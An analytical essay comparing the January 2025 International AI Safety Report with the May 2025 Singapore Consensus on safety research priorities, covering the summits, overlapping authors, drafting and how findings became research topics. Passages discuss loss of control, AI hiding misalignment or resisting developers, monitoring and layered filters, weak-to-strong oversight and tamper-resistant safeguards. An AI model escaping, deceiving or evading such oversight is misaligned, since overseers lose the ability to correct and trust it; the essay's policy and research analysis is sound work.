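# How the Singapore Consensus Builds on the International AI Safety Report

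## The summits that led to an evidence review and then a research agenda

In the first half of 2025, international groups of experts published two documents on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI): the International AI Safety Report in January, and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities in May. The Report is an evidence review. It covers what research has and has not established about AI's abilities, its risks and ways to manage them, and leaves the decisions to governments. The Consensus is a research agenda that lists technical problems for scientists and funders to work on next. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that it "builds on" the Report, and it draws research proposals from the Report and about a dozen other lists of priorities. New editions of both documents followed in 2026.

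Both groups of experts concentrate on general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which distinguishes a model, the mathematical engine (such as GPT-4), from a system, the application people use (such as ChatGPT). A chatbot that handles only text counts as general-purpose AI, and so does AlphaFold 3, which performs many tasks within structural biology. Narrow AI, which does one job or a few similar ones, does not. General-purpose AI is also different from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a possible future AI that would match or surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

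### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries present, which included China, Singapore and the United States, agreed to support a scientific report on "frontier AI", the most capable models at the time. The summit's chair set out the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). Bengio, whom the UK had commissioned to lead the work, would summarise existing research without producing new research. The writers would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. An Expert Advisory Panel from the participating countries would advise them, and the UK would provide a secretariat.

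Under the same terms, the writers also had to "identify areas of research priority". The Report's mandate therefore included the idea behind the Consensus from the start, alongside the ban on policy advice. The two instructions are compatible, since one can urge scientists to find better ways of measuring a model's dangerous abilities without urging any government to license the model. But naming a priority is still a kind of recommendation, which is slightly awkward in a mainly descriptive document.

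Bengio's group published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), on 17 May 2024. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* presented it as material for the AI Seoul Summit the following week. The writers defined their subject as general-purpose AI and openly recorded their disagreements about how fast AI would advance and how likely the most serious risks were. Bengio wrote in the foreword that he hoped this openness would stimulate research as well as inform policy.

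Governments backed the project in two statements at Seoul. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union looked forward to the final Report before the next summit, in France. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and aimed to have proposals ready by then. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) went further on science. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared that they meant to use assessments such as the Report to guide their policies, and to coordinate their safety research, including by defining priorities. Singapore joined both statements, but China, which had been at Bletchley, joined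 neither.

### The full Report of January 2025

The full Report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit in Paris. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* said the Report was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Bengio and the other writers organised the evidence under three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist for mitigating them. They wrote that the Report "does not recommend specific policies", on the grounds that policymakers must decide for themselves how to weigh AI's benefits against its risks and how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves.

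The Report's experts "collectively had full discretion over its content", and Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed to their complete independence. The UK still handled the administration. Its AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat, and the Report carries Crown copyright and a number in a government research series. The UK government (2025) had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until the Report had a long-term international home. According to a disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer, or any government that supported it.

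The Report of January 2025 already makes much of the case for a research agenda in its description of the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on weak evidence may impose useless measures, but if they wait for proof, a risk may arrive before they have prepared for it. Students' cheating with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The writers faced this problem themselves. They stopped gathering evidence on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were well above anything they had reviewed. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the risk assessments were written, and calling for research into what the results meant for safety.

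A more careful literature review cannot remove this dilemma, but research that produces evidence sooner would ease it. The International AI Safety Report listed questions on which, it said, researchers broadly agreed that progress would help: how to measure advances in capability, where to set risk thresholds, how policymakers can get the information they need, how to assess risks reliably, how models work internally, and how to design them to behave reliably. Its descriptions of gaps in the literature were meant as "a spur to further research", but it did not turn the questions into a programme of work.

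### What happened to safety in Paris

France held the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli interpreted the new name as a shift in focus from AI safety to AI adoption. More than 1,000 people attended, whereas the UK had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

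The governments at Seoul had wanted the Report in time for the Paris summit, but it received little prominence there. Bengio discussed it at side events. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on catastrophic risk, complained that the organisers had consigned it to "a back room", while companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, Paris was also supposed to build on the promises about thresholds made at Seoul, but ignored them. Caroli gives a milder account, in which many companies had kept the safety commitments they made at Seoul but preferred to use the stage in Paris for new products.

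About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, including France, China and India. The United Kingdom and the United States declined, for largely different reasons. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The US government gave no exact reason, but Caroli reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry and, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety."

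Several critics thought the summit had neglected severe risks. Bengio wrote that world leaders had missed an opportunity to take these risks seriously, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar complaint. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration, blamed the declaration's weakness for the refusals. Other critics were concerned about different harms. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who also spoke to Davies, wanted more attention to the damage AI was already doing and to poorer countries' unequal access to computing power.

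Others defended the change of emphasis. MacCarthy (2025) argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that the fear of AI escaping human control had always distracted governments from more urgent dangers, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and help for amateurs who want to build biological weapons. He wanted governments to keep testing models for these dangers. He also regretted the British and American refusals to sign, because he thought two more signatures would have helped set aside the speculative risks for good. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li found the summit "energizing" and asked leaders to go by "science, not science fiction". Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official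 results might be thin.

The Report of January 2025 partly supports both camps. It found growing evidence for several of the dangers on MacCarthy's list, and broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control. But expert opinion on whether AI could do so in the following several years ranged from implausible to likely, so "science fiction" is a poor description of that risk. Bengio went further in his own name than the Report did. He wrote in February that science showed major risks on a timescale that demanded much more of world leaders, while the Report he had chaired recorded that some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away.

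### Why Singapore convened scientists in April 2025

The Paris summit led Ó hÉigeartaigh to advise against trying to steer the next summit, in India, back towards the aims of Bletchley. He argued that safety and security needed their own processes, close to the technical experts, and suggested that a state on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, might act as a bridge. He was later listed as a contributor to the Consensus.

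Singapore's government brought scientists together for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit and before the Delhi summit of February 2026. The meeting was part of the government's own conference series, the Singapore Conference on AI. Davies wrote in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Singapore had decided not to wait for India. Tegmark, who helped plan the meeting and coordinate the writing, explained its political purpose to Davies. He said Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and the Singapore government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement".

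Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, gave other reasons for holding the conference. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) did not discuss the dispute over the declaration and mentioned Paris only as the place where the Report was launched. She argued that Singapore has long held high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, but that research matters more in AI safety because the science is still young. The conference was also timed to follow the arrival of some 8,500 participants in the city for a leading machine-learning conference. The series itself began before the dispute, in December 2023, when participants drew up twelve questions about the future of AI. Teo now wanted to move "from questions to action" with a roadmap for safety research that would build on those questions and on the Report.

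In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also worried that AI's capabilities were outpacing anyone's ability to evaluate them. Countries in Southeast Asia were adopting AI quickly, and the officials wanted research to take account of the region's needs early on.

Tegmark's claim about the Singapore meeting fits the British refusal fairly well, since the UK government objected that the Paris text was too weak on security. It does not fit the American refusal, because Vance objected to the priority given to safety itself. The agreement reached in Singapore was also of a different kind. People can disagree about how likely a disaster is, or whether to regulate against it, and still agree that better tests of AI models would be worth having. The Report had recorded this kind of agreement three months earlier. The hosts also set out to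 find agreement. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the aim as to "demonstrate substantial consensus" on research areas, and Song and colleagues designed the text to bring together points of broad consensus. A document made this way is good evidence that common ground exists, but much weaker evidence about how much remains in dispute.

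The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is dated 8 May 2025. It came from a meeting outside the series of summits that began at Bletchley. Song and colleagues record that the participants were researchers, company staff and some officials from 11 countries, all contributing in their individual capacities, though Davies called them "leaders from 11 countries". No government signed the text, and it is not binding. It covers technical research and leaves out research on AI policy, although Teo had opened the meeting by hoping to turn safety research into "real, effective policy". Singapore had a separate forum for policy, a closed-door roundtable on digital trust that Teo chaired on 28 May. Teo's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025) reports that ministers and senior officials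 from 18 countries and international organisations discussed how to advance the science of AI safety.

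## Who wrote and backed both documents

Several of the people who led the work on the Consensus of May 2025 had already worked on the Report of January 2025. For the Report, Bengio lists the 96 experts he mentions in his foreword: a chair, 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers and 32 senior advisers. This total does not include the secretariat or the outside reviewers. For the Consensus, Song and colleagues list 106 individual contributors, but that list omits seven of the eight members of the planning committee, who bring the total to 113. The list on the conference website, *Participants of SCAI 2025* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), has 111 entries.

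Matching names alone would be risky, so affiliations matter too. Yi Zeng is a common name, for example, but both lists place him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Julian Michael is at New York University in the first list and at the company Scale AI in the second. Twelve people contributed to both documents:

| Name | Role in the Report (January 2025) | Role in the Consensus (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
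| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Planning committee |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Writing coordinator |
| Stephen Casper | Writer | Writing coordinator |
| Denise Wong | Panel member for Singapore | Contributor |
| Yi Zeng | Panel member for China | Contributor |
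| David Dalrymple | Senior adviser | Contributor |
| Shayne Longpre | Writer | Contributor |
| Julian Michael | Writer | Contributor |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer | Contributor |

These twelve are about an eighth of the Report's experts and a tenth of the Consensus's contributors. Two members of the Report's secretariat also took part in Singapore: Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and Freya Hempleman of the UK AI Safety Institute. The Singapore Conference on AI's profile page, *Freya Hempleman* (2025), lists her as the secretariat's international lead.

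The overlap is much larger among the people who had the most control over the text. Eight planners prepared the first draft of the Consensus, and four of them had worked on the Report, as had two of the five writing coordinators. Max Tegmark was in both groups, so they had twelve members in total. The six who had worked on the Report included its chair and its scientific lead.

Singapore's government also had a part in both documents. Denise Wong, its nominee to the Report's panel, worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which organised the April 2025 meeting, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. Two of her IMDA colleagues, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, were writing coordinators for the Consensus. The UK had a more distant role in the Report. It housed the secretariat, but none of the writers worked for a government department.

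### Who joined in Singapore and who dropped out

The most obvious newcomers were employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Song and colleagues list eleven people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft Research, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. None of the Report's 96 experts contributed as an employee of these companies, although four of the six companies had reviewed a draft. OpenAI and xAI were not among the reviewers in January 2025.

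The Consensus also involved more safety organisations. The new ones included METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Chinese participation grew too. The Report had three experts from Tsinghua University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the Consensus has thirteen people from those two institutions, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

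Only two of the 33 panel members, Wong and Yi Zeng, contributed to the Consensus. Some of the other members' governments and organisations sent different people, who came from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. But the Consensus lists nobody from an institution in Africa, India, Indonesia or Brazil, all of which had supplied panel members. It is therefore narrower geographically than the Report, even though it has more contributors.

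The economists who advised on the Report, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund, also did not take part in the Consensus. The Report has a section on the labour market, but the Consensus covers technical research, which requires little macroeconomic expertise, so their absence matters less than it might seem.

The absence of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the Consensus is harder to dismiss. They are the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and they doubt many predictions of catastrophe. Kapoor was one of the Report's writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Researchers with their views might accept most of the technical projects in the Consensus but object to the prominence of some, such as research on AI escaping human control. The lists do not show whether the organisers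 invited them. Geoffrey Hinton, who is much more worried about human extinction, also advised on the Report and is missing from the Consensus, so the organisers did not simply keep the pessimists.

### Two ways of drafting

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the Report. The Chair appointed the writers and senior advisers and had the final say on scope and wording. Panel members commented on drafts and met at least twice for each version. If they disagreed, the Chair and secretariat were to look for a consensus, and if none emerged, the Chair decided. Members who still objected could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The writers also had to explain where experts disagreed and why.

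Outside reviewers then read the January 2025 edition. Bengio lists 19 civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society, and 14 companies, including Anthropic and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That is too strong if it means that they had no effect on the text, since according to the same page the reviewers' input was valuable and the writers included feedback "where needed". It more plausibly means that companies and governments could suggest changes but not insist on them.

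The Consensus was written more quickly. The eight planners prepared a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending the meeting. More than 100 people discussed it in Singapore, and the coordinators revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. The Consensus came out twelve days after the meeting. Song and colleagues do not describe a vote, outside review or a way to record dissent. IMDA officials called the text a "living document" in *Strengthening global AI Safety* and asked for more feedback, which gave critics a chance to influence later editions.

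The two groups also treated disagreement differently. The International AI Safety Report had to describe it, whereas the Singapore Consensus was designed to find common ground, so a proposal that divided participants was a natural candidate for rewording or removal.

The disclaimers also differ. Contributors to the Consensus spoke only for themselves, so the eleven employees of AI companies did not commit their companies to fund or carry out any of the research. The Report's disclaimer is broader because it covers governments as well as individuals. The second edition softened its wording slightly, from "does not represent" their views to "does not necessarily represent" them. Neither document is good evidence that a particular contributor agrees with a particular sentence.

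### What it means for a government to back the Report

Song and colleagues wrongly describe the Report as "backed by 33 governments". Thirty countries nominated members of the 2025 panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The mistake probably came from the UK government's page about the Report, which used the phrase "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations".

Nominating a panel member was also weaker than backing the report, since the government was only choosing someone to comment on drafts. It did not approve the findings or promise to act on them. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. Some leaders pledged at Seoul to use such assessments in their policies, but they did so in a separate statement.

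Some members were government officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI, but Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer and Chile an academic. Their only job besides commenting on drafts was to share and promote the findings at home. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, said he had worked as a conduit to the country's AI experts. Countries were counted even if nobody held their seat. On 4 July 2025, the list of members for Bengio's second edition included Australia and the Philippines, though both were "awaiting nomination". Australia's seat later went to Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

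The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce on the January 2025 panel and another on the July list. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November update between the two editions, still described a panel from 30 countries. The United States was no longer on the panel by February 2026, when *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) listed 29 nominating countries and the same three international bodies.

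Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The US government has not publicly explained why. It may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general. The second explanation fits its behaviour at a UN Security Council debate, where it strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This evidence is only circumstantial, because the Report does not govern anything.

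The US withdrawal had little effect on the drafting, because the writers controlled the content either way. It matters more for the Report's claim to address all the major AI powers, since the United States is home to most of the leading developers, while China kept its place on the panel. The effect on the Consensus was smaller still, because it never had formal government backing and neither edition lists a contributor from a US federal agency.

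In the July 2026 edition of the Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the Report "backed by 29 national governments". The number is now correct, but "backed" still suggests that the governments did more than make nominations.

### The same comparison in 2026

By July 2026, the leadership of the Consensus had grown to 14 steering committee members and seven writing coordinators. Seven of these 21 people had worked on the February 2026 Report, compared with half of the leadership a year earlier. Song remained on the committee but was no longer one of the Report's advisers, while Casper and Mindermann were now two of the three lead writers of the Consensus. Apart from its panel, the 2026 Report lists 60 people as chair, writers or advisers, and ten of them contributed to the 2026 Consensus: Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Andrew Yao, Casper, Mindermann, Ng, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm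 Murray and Stephen Clare. Denise Wong also contributed, and she would be the eleventh if she kept the panel seat she held in July 2025. Nobody else on the July 2025 list of panel members took part. Other contributors to the Consensus included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and an official from India's electronics ministry. The Report listed no Chinese company among its reviewers that year, but it had added OpenAI.

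### Whether shared authors weaken the agreement

Half of the people leading the Singapore Consensus had also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and they used the Report as their main source. If Bengio, Mindermann and Casper had overestimated the importance of some problem in January, they would probably have done so again in May. The Consensus reflects the agreement that Tegmark described to Euronews (2025), but it is not independent confirmation of the Report's findings by a second scientific body.

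Of the Consensus's 113 contributors, 101 were not among the Report's experts, and some had reasons to object. A company employee might resist research that leads to expensive safety tests, and a Chinese scientist might resist an agenda written mainly by Westerners. They had several chances to criticise a draft. Shared authors also help the Consensus build on the Report accurately, since they are less likely to misread their own findings.

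This is a good reply to the charge that a small circle merely repeated itself, but a less convincing defence of independence. The participants commented on a list that the planners had already drawn up, and asking for an extra paragraph is easier than arguing that the whole list has the wrong emphasis. People who thought the emphasis was wrong may also have been less likely to attend. The Consensus is better evidence that the Report's concerns were acceptable to a wider group, including competing companies and scientists from rival countries, than that they were correct.

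## How the Report's findings became research priorities

Each of the three parts of the May 2025 Consensus begins with a link to a section of the January 2025 Report. All three links lead to the Report's last chapter, which covers techniques for managing risk.

| Part of the Consensus | Linked section of the Report | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 3.3, Risk identification and assessment | How likely and how severe a harm is |
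| Development | 3.4.1, Training more trustworthy models | How to specify, build and verify a system that behaves as intended |
| Control | 3.4.2, Monitoring and intervention | How to watch a system in use and step in when necessary |

The links between the two documents are only a rough guide, because the Consensus classifies some topics differently. The Report treats the supervision of stronger AI by weaker overseers as a question of training, while the Consensus puts it under Control. The Consensus also moves techniques for explaining a model's outputs from monitoring to Development.

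The grouping follows a principle called defence in depth, which the Report describes as layering several protections when no single one is enough. A developer might train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, then add one filter for users' questions and another for the chatbot's answers. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three, but if the layers tend to miss the same requests, it could be as many as one in ten. The Report found that scientists did not yet have a thorough quantitative understanding of how well monitoring works in real use. The Singapore Consensus therefore asks researchers to combine several methods of control and estimate the chance that they succeed together.

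The Consensus has no counterpart to the Report's chapters on capabilities and risks, but it lists some of their topics as things to measure. For example, it includes effects on jobs, market concentration and misinformation among its subjects for field studies. It omits copyright and AI's environmental impact, which also have sections in the Report's chapter on risks.

The omission of section 3.4.3, on methods for protecting privacy, is more surprising because the section is technical and ends with questions for researchers, such as how much personal data is in training sets, how likely models are to reveal it, and how to make strong encryption practical for large models. Song and colleagues mention privacy mainly as an impact to study and as an obstacle to tracking how people use AI. They do not explain why they left the methods out.

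The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, though it acknowledges that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. It therefore leaves out the Report's discussion of why competing companies and countries might accept larger risks. The boundary is not strict, since the part on Control includes research on how institutions could adapt to AI and on how well companies' risk-management frameworks work.

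### From the evidence dilemma to methods of foresight

The evidence dilemma is about when governments should act on a risk. The Singapore Consensus restates it faithfully but responds by calling for research into better ways of analysing risks that have not yet occurred.

The request has a clear basis in section 3.3 of the Report. AI developers usually build a model and then test it, whereas engineers in other industries analyse what could go wrong before they finish a design. The Report found that AI developers often overlooked this analysis, and that researchers had only begun to adapt techniques for it to AI. One is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Another is the bow-tie diagram, which has the feared event in the middle, its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the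 other. The Consensus includes both, along with scenario planning and the probabilistic methods used in nuclear power. It also argues that such techniques were crucial in past debates over smoking and the ozone layer.

The Report described two ways to ease the dilemma. Some frameworks trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The Consensus includes both ideas as research topics but leaves out the question of who should impose the requirements.

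Foresight methods may be of limited use in resolving the dilemma, because they organise expert judgement more than they produce new evidence. If experts disagree about a future risk because nobody has observed it, a Delphi study may do little more than record the disagreement carefully. That record would still help a government that has to decide anyway.

### From weak tests to a science of measurement

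The Report criticised the tests available in 2024. Small changes to the wording of a question could significantly change a model's performance, and some models had seen the test questions in training. A model could pass the bar exam without being able to write an effective legal brief. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, uncovered more problems, but failing to find a problem did not show that the problem was unlikely. The Report identified a major gap in research on whether the tests were valid, reliable and practical.

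The Singapore Consensus places this work under metrology, the science of measurement. It calls for standardised, repeatable and precise tests, and distinguishes three kinds of validity. A test has internal validity if it measures a real ability and not just skill at taking tests, external validity if its results carry over to ordinary use, and construct validity if it captures an abstract concept such as deception. The Consensus also calls for better ways to uncover abilities that a model rarely shows, and to measure propensities, since a model that knows how to hack a bank may not be inclined to do it.

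The Consensus is more hopeful than the Report about measurement. It expects measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins and to help identify the capability level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. According to the Report, tests of a model alone cannot support reliable quantitative conclusions without strong assumptions about how people would use the model. More precise tests do not remove that problem, but field studies of real users, which the Consensus also recommends, have a better chance of reducing it.

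Some of the Report's concerns about who does the testing also carried over. The Report said that outside evaluators had too little access to models and sometimes only a few days to test them. The Consensus has a section on infrastructure that would let outsiders test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer their exact tests. The Report also recommended involving affected communities and ordinary users, who may notice harms that specialists miss. The Consensus includes little of this beyond a call for "inclusion" and a mention of rewards for users who report flaws.

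### From disagreement about loss of control to better assessment

In a loss-of-control scenario, AI comes to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Section 2.2.3 of the Report says the likelihood that AI would actively cause this depends mainly on whether it develops the abilities to undermine control and whether it would use them. The Singapore Consensus quotes the Report's finding that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is in the next several years, and treats the disagreement as a reason for research. It argues that better methods would produce more evidence and more consensus.

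The Singapore Consensus asks researchers to forecast the relevant abilities, to study how often and why models use them against their developers' wishes, and to estimate how likely each promising method of control is to work. As an example of such an estimate, it cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of how reliably weaker AI can oversee stronger AI. Three of the study's four authors, including Tegmark, also contributed to the Consensus.

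The Report's list of gaps was more specific. Nobody knew which combinations of abilities would be enough for AI to escape control, or under what conditions more capable AI would be easier or harder to align with human intentions. Some mathematical models of the problem relied on the unrealistic assumption that every way a system might generalise from its training was equally likely. The Report also included some reassuring evidence, for example that training on human feedback had substantially reduced certain kinds of unwanted behaviour. The Consensus has much less of this detail. Its only example of the range of opinion is the statement by AI researchers and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which represents one side.

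Passive loss of control, in which people stop checking AI's decisions because they trust it too much or cannot keep up, also gets less attention in the Singapore Consensus than in the Report. The Report said this possibility had received particularly little study. The Consensus includes it in its definition of loss of control, but the assessment research it describes is mostly about AI that actively resists control.

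The Report had already made a conditional case for studying such a contested risk. If the risk is substantial, the Report argued, resolving it will require a lot of technical work in advance. If AI also progresses extremely fast and often hides its misalignment, waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time. This is a good argument for research even when the evidence is thin, because studying a danger that turns out to be imaginary wastes a grant, while an unnecessary law can burden a whole industry. It is a weaker argument for spending more on this risk than on harms AI is already causing, and the Consensus offers no way to compare the two.

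### From open-weight models to resistance to tampering

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. According to section 2.4 of the Report, releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. It also helps outside researchers find flaws and lets people who cannot afford to train a model adapt an existing one, for example to a minority language.

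The International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that open release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do with closed models or other technology. Early studies found that chatbots from 2023 did not significantly increase the risk from biological weapons compared with existing technology. Open image generators, however, had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

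Song and colleagues turn this into the engineering problem of building safeguards that still work after someone alters the model. Existing safeguards often failed after only dozens of steps of further training on harmful data. The Consensus suggests changing how models learn in the first place and developing tools to trace modified models. It also argues that resistance to tampering could protect closed models against unforeseen attacks, a point missing from the Report's section on openness.

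The research is a sensible response to the Report, which found that methods for removing dangerous knowledge often only suppressed it. But the Consensus omits two things the Report discussed: the benefits of openness and the idea of judging each release by its marginal risk. It does recommend studies that compare people who have a particular AI system with people who do not. These would help, but they would not show how much of the danger came from making the weights public.

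### Thirteen other sources

Song and colleagues also drew on thirteen other research frameworks. Three came from AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and two from government bodies (the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). Groups of researchers produced the other eight, which range from a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety to an MIT database of AI risks.

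These sources broadened the Consensus, but some of them shared writers with it. Bengio, Song and Mindermann co-wrote one on managing extreme risks, and Casper co-wrote another on technical problems in AI governance. The Consensus cites papers throughout but does not record which proposals came from which framework, so it is impossible to calculate what share came from the Report.

### Areas of mutual interest

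The Singapore Consensus adds a discussion of who might do the research together. It defines areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers would see a benefit to themselves in sharing widely. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety. Its examples in AI include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, lessons about risk management and some tests for dangerous abilities.

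They cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Bengio and Mindermann. The paper examines four dangers of cooperation. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

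Bucknall and colleagues judged that verification and shared protocols would be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. The Consensus cites their paper to support cooperation on verification and risk-management standards, which fits their judgment, but also on risk evaluations, which they rated as harder. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, since Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations, and Song and colleagues accept that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

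The comparison with aircraft works best for incident reports. Manufacturers can learn from each other's crashes without revealing much of military value. But a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may involve information that governments want to keep secret.

Song and colleagues argue that nobody benefits from AI incidents because they would harm everyone. The Report only partly supports this idea of mutual interest. It describes computer hardware that might one day let countries verify an agreement without exposing commercial secrets, though the research was at an early stage. But it also points out that society may bear many of the costs of AI's harms, while developers pay for prevention. A company can therefore want fewer accidents and still spend too little on preventing them.

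### Limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence

To make AI safer, the Consensus also adds a recommendation for research on systems that lack at least one of three properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It describes AGI as the combination of all three, a scheme it takes from a publication of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its field but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor highly intelligent. The Consensus recommends research on such systems because both examples are easy to control.

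The Report partly supports the Consensus's proposals to limit AI's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its section on training mentions AI that could advance science without acting autonomously, and its discussion of loss of control explains why autonomous agents could be more dangerous. It also covers methods for making a model forget hazardous subjects, which would limit the model's generality, but finds that they often fail to remove the knowledge. The three linked sections do not propose limiting intelligence. The Consensus cites no research for that proposal either, and its two citations for limiting generality lead to the same paper.

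Both documents cover general-purpose AI, which also creates some tension, because a system with enough of its generality removed becomes narrow AI. The line between the two is hard to draw, and the Report counted AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, as general-purpose.

### Priorities without a ranking

Song and colleagues do not rank their priorities or set a budget for them. They occasionally indicate that a topic is neglected. For instance, they cite a survey that found too little work on deliberately flawed models, which researchers build to check whether safety methods can detect the flaws. But they do not say whether a funder should support this work before privacy-preserving audits or better off-switches. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the Singaporean officials wrote that all three parts of the Consensus deserve "urgent and sustained attention".

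*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided the field into 105 research areas and asked specialists to rate the ones they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area scored highly for importance if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. It scored highly for tractability if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The two average scores were multiplied to rank the areas.

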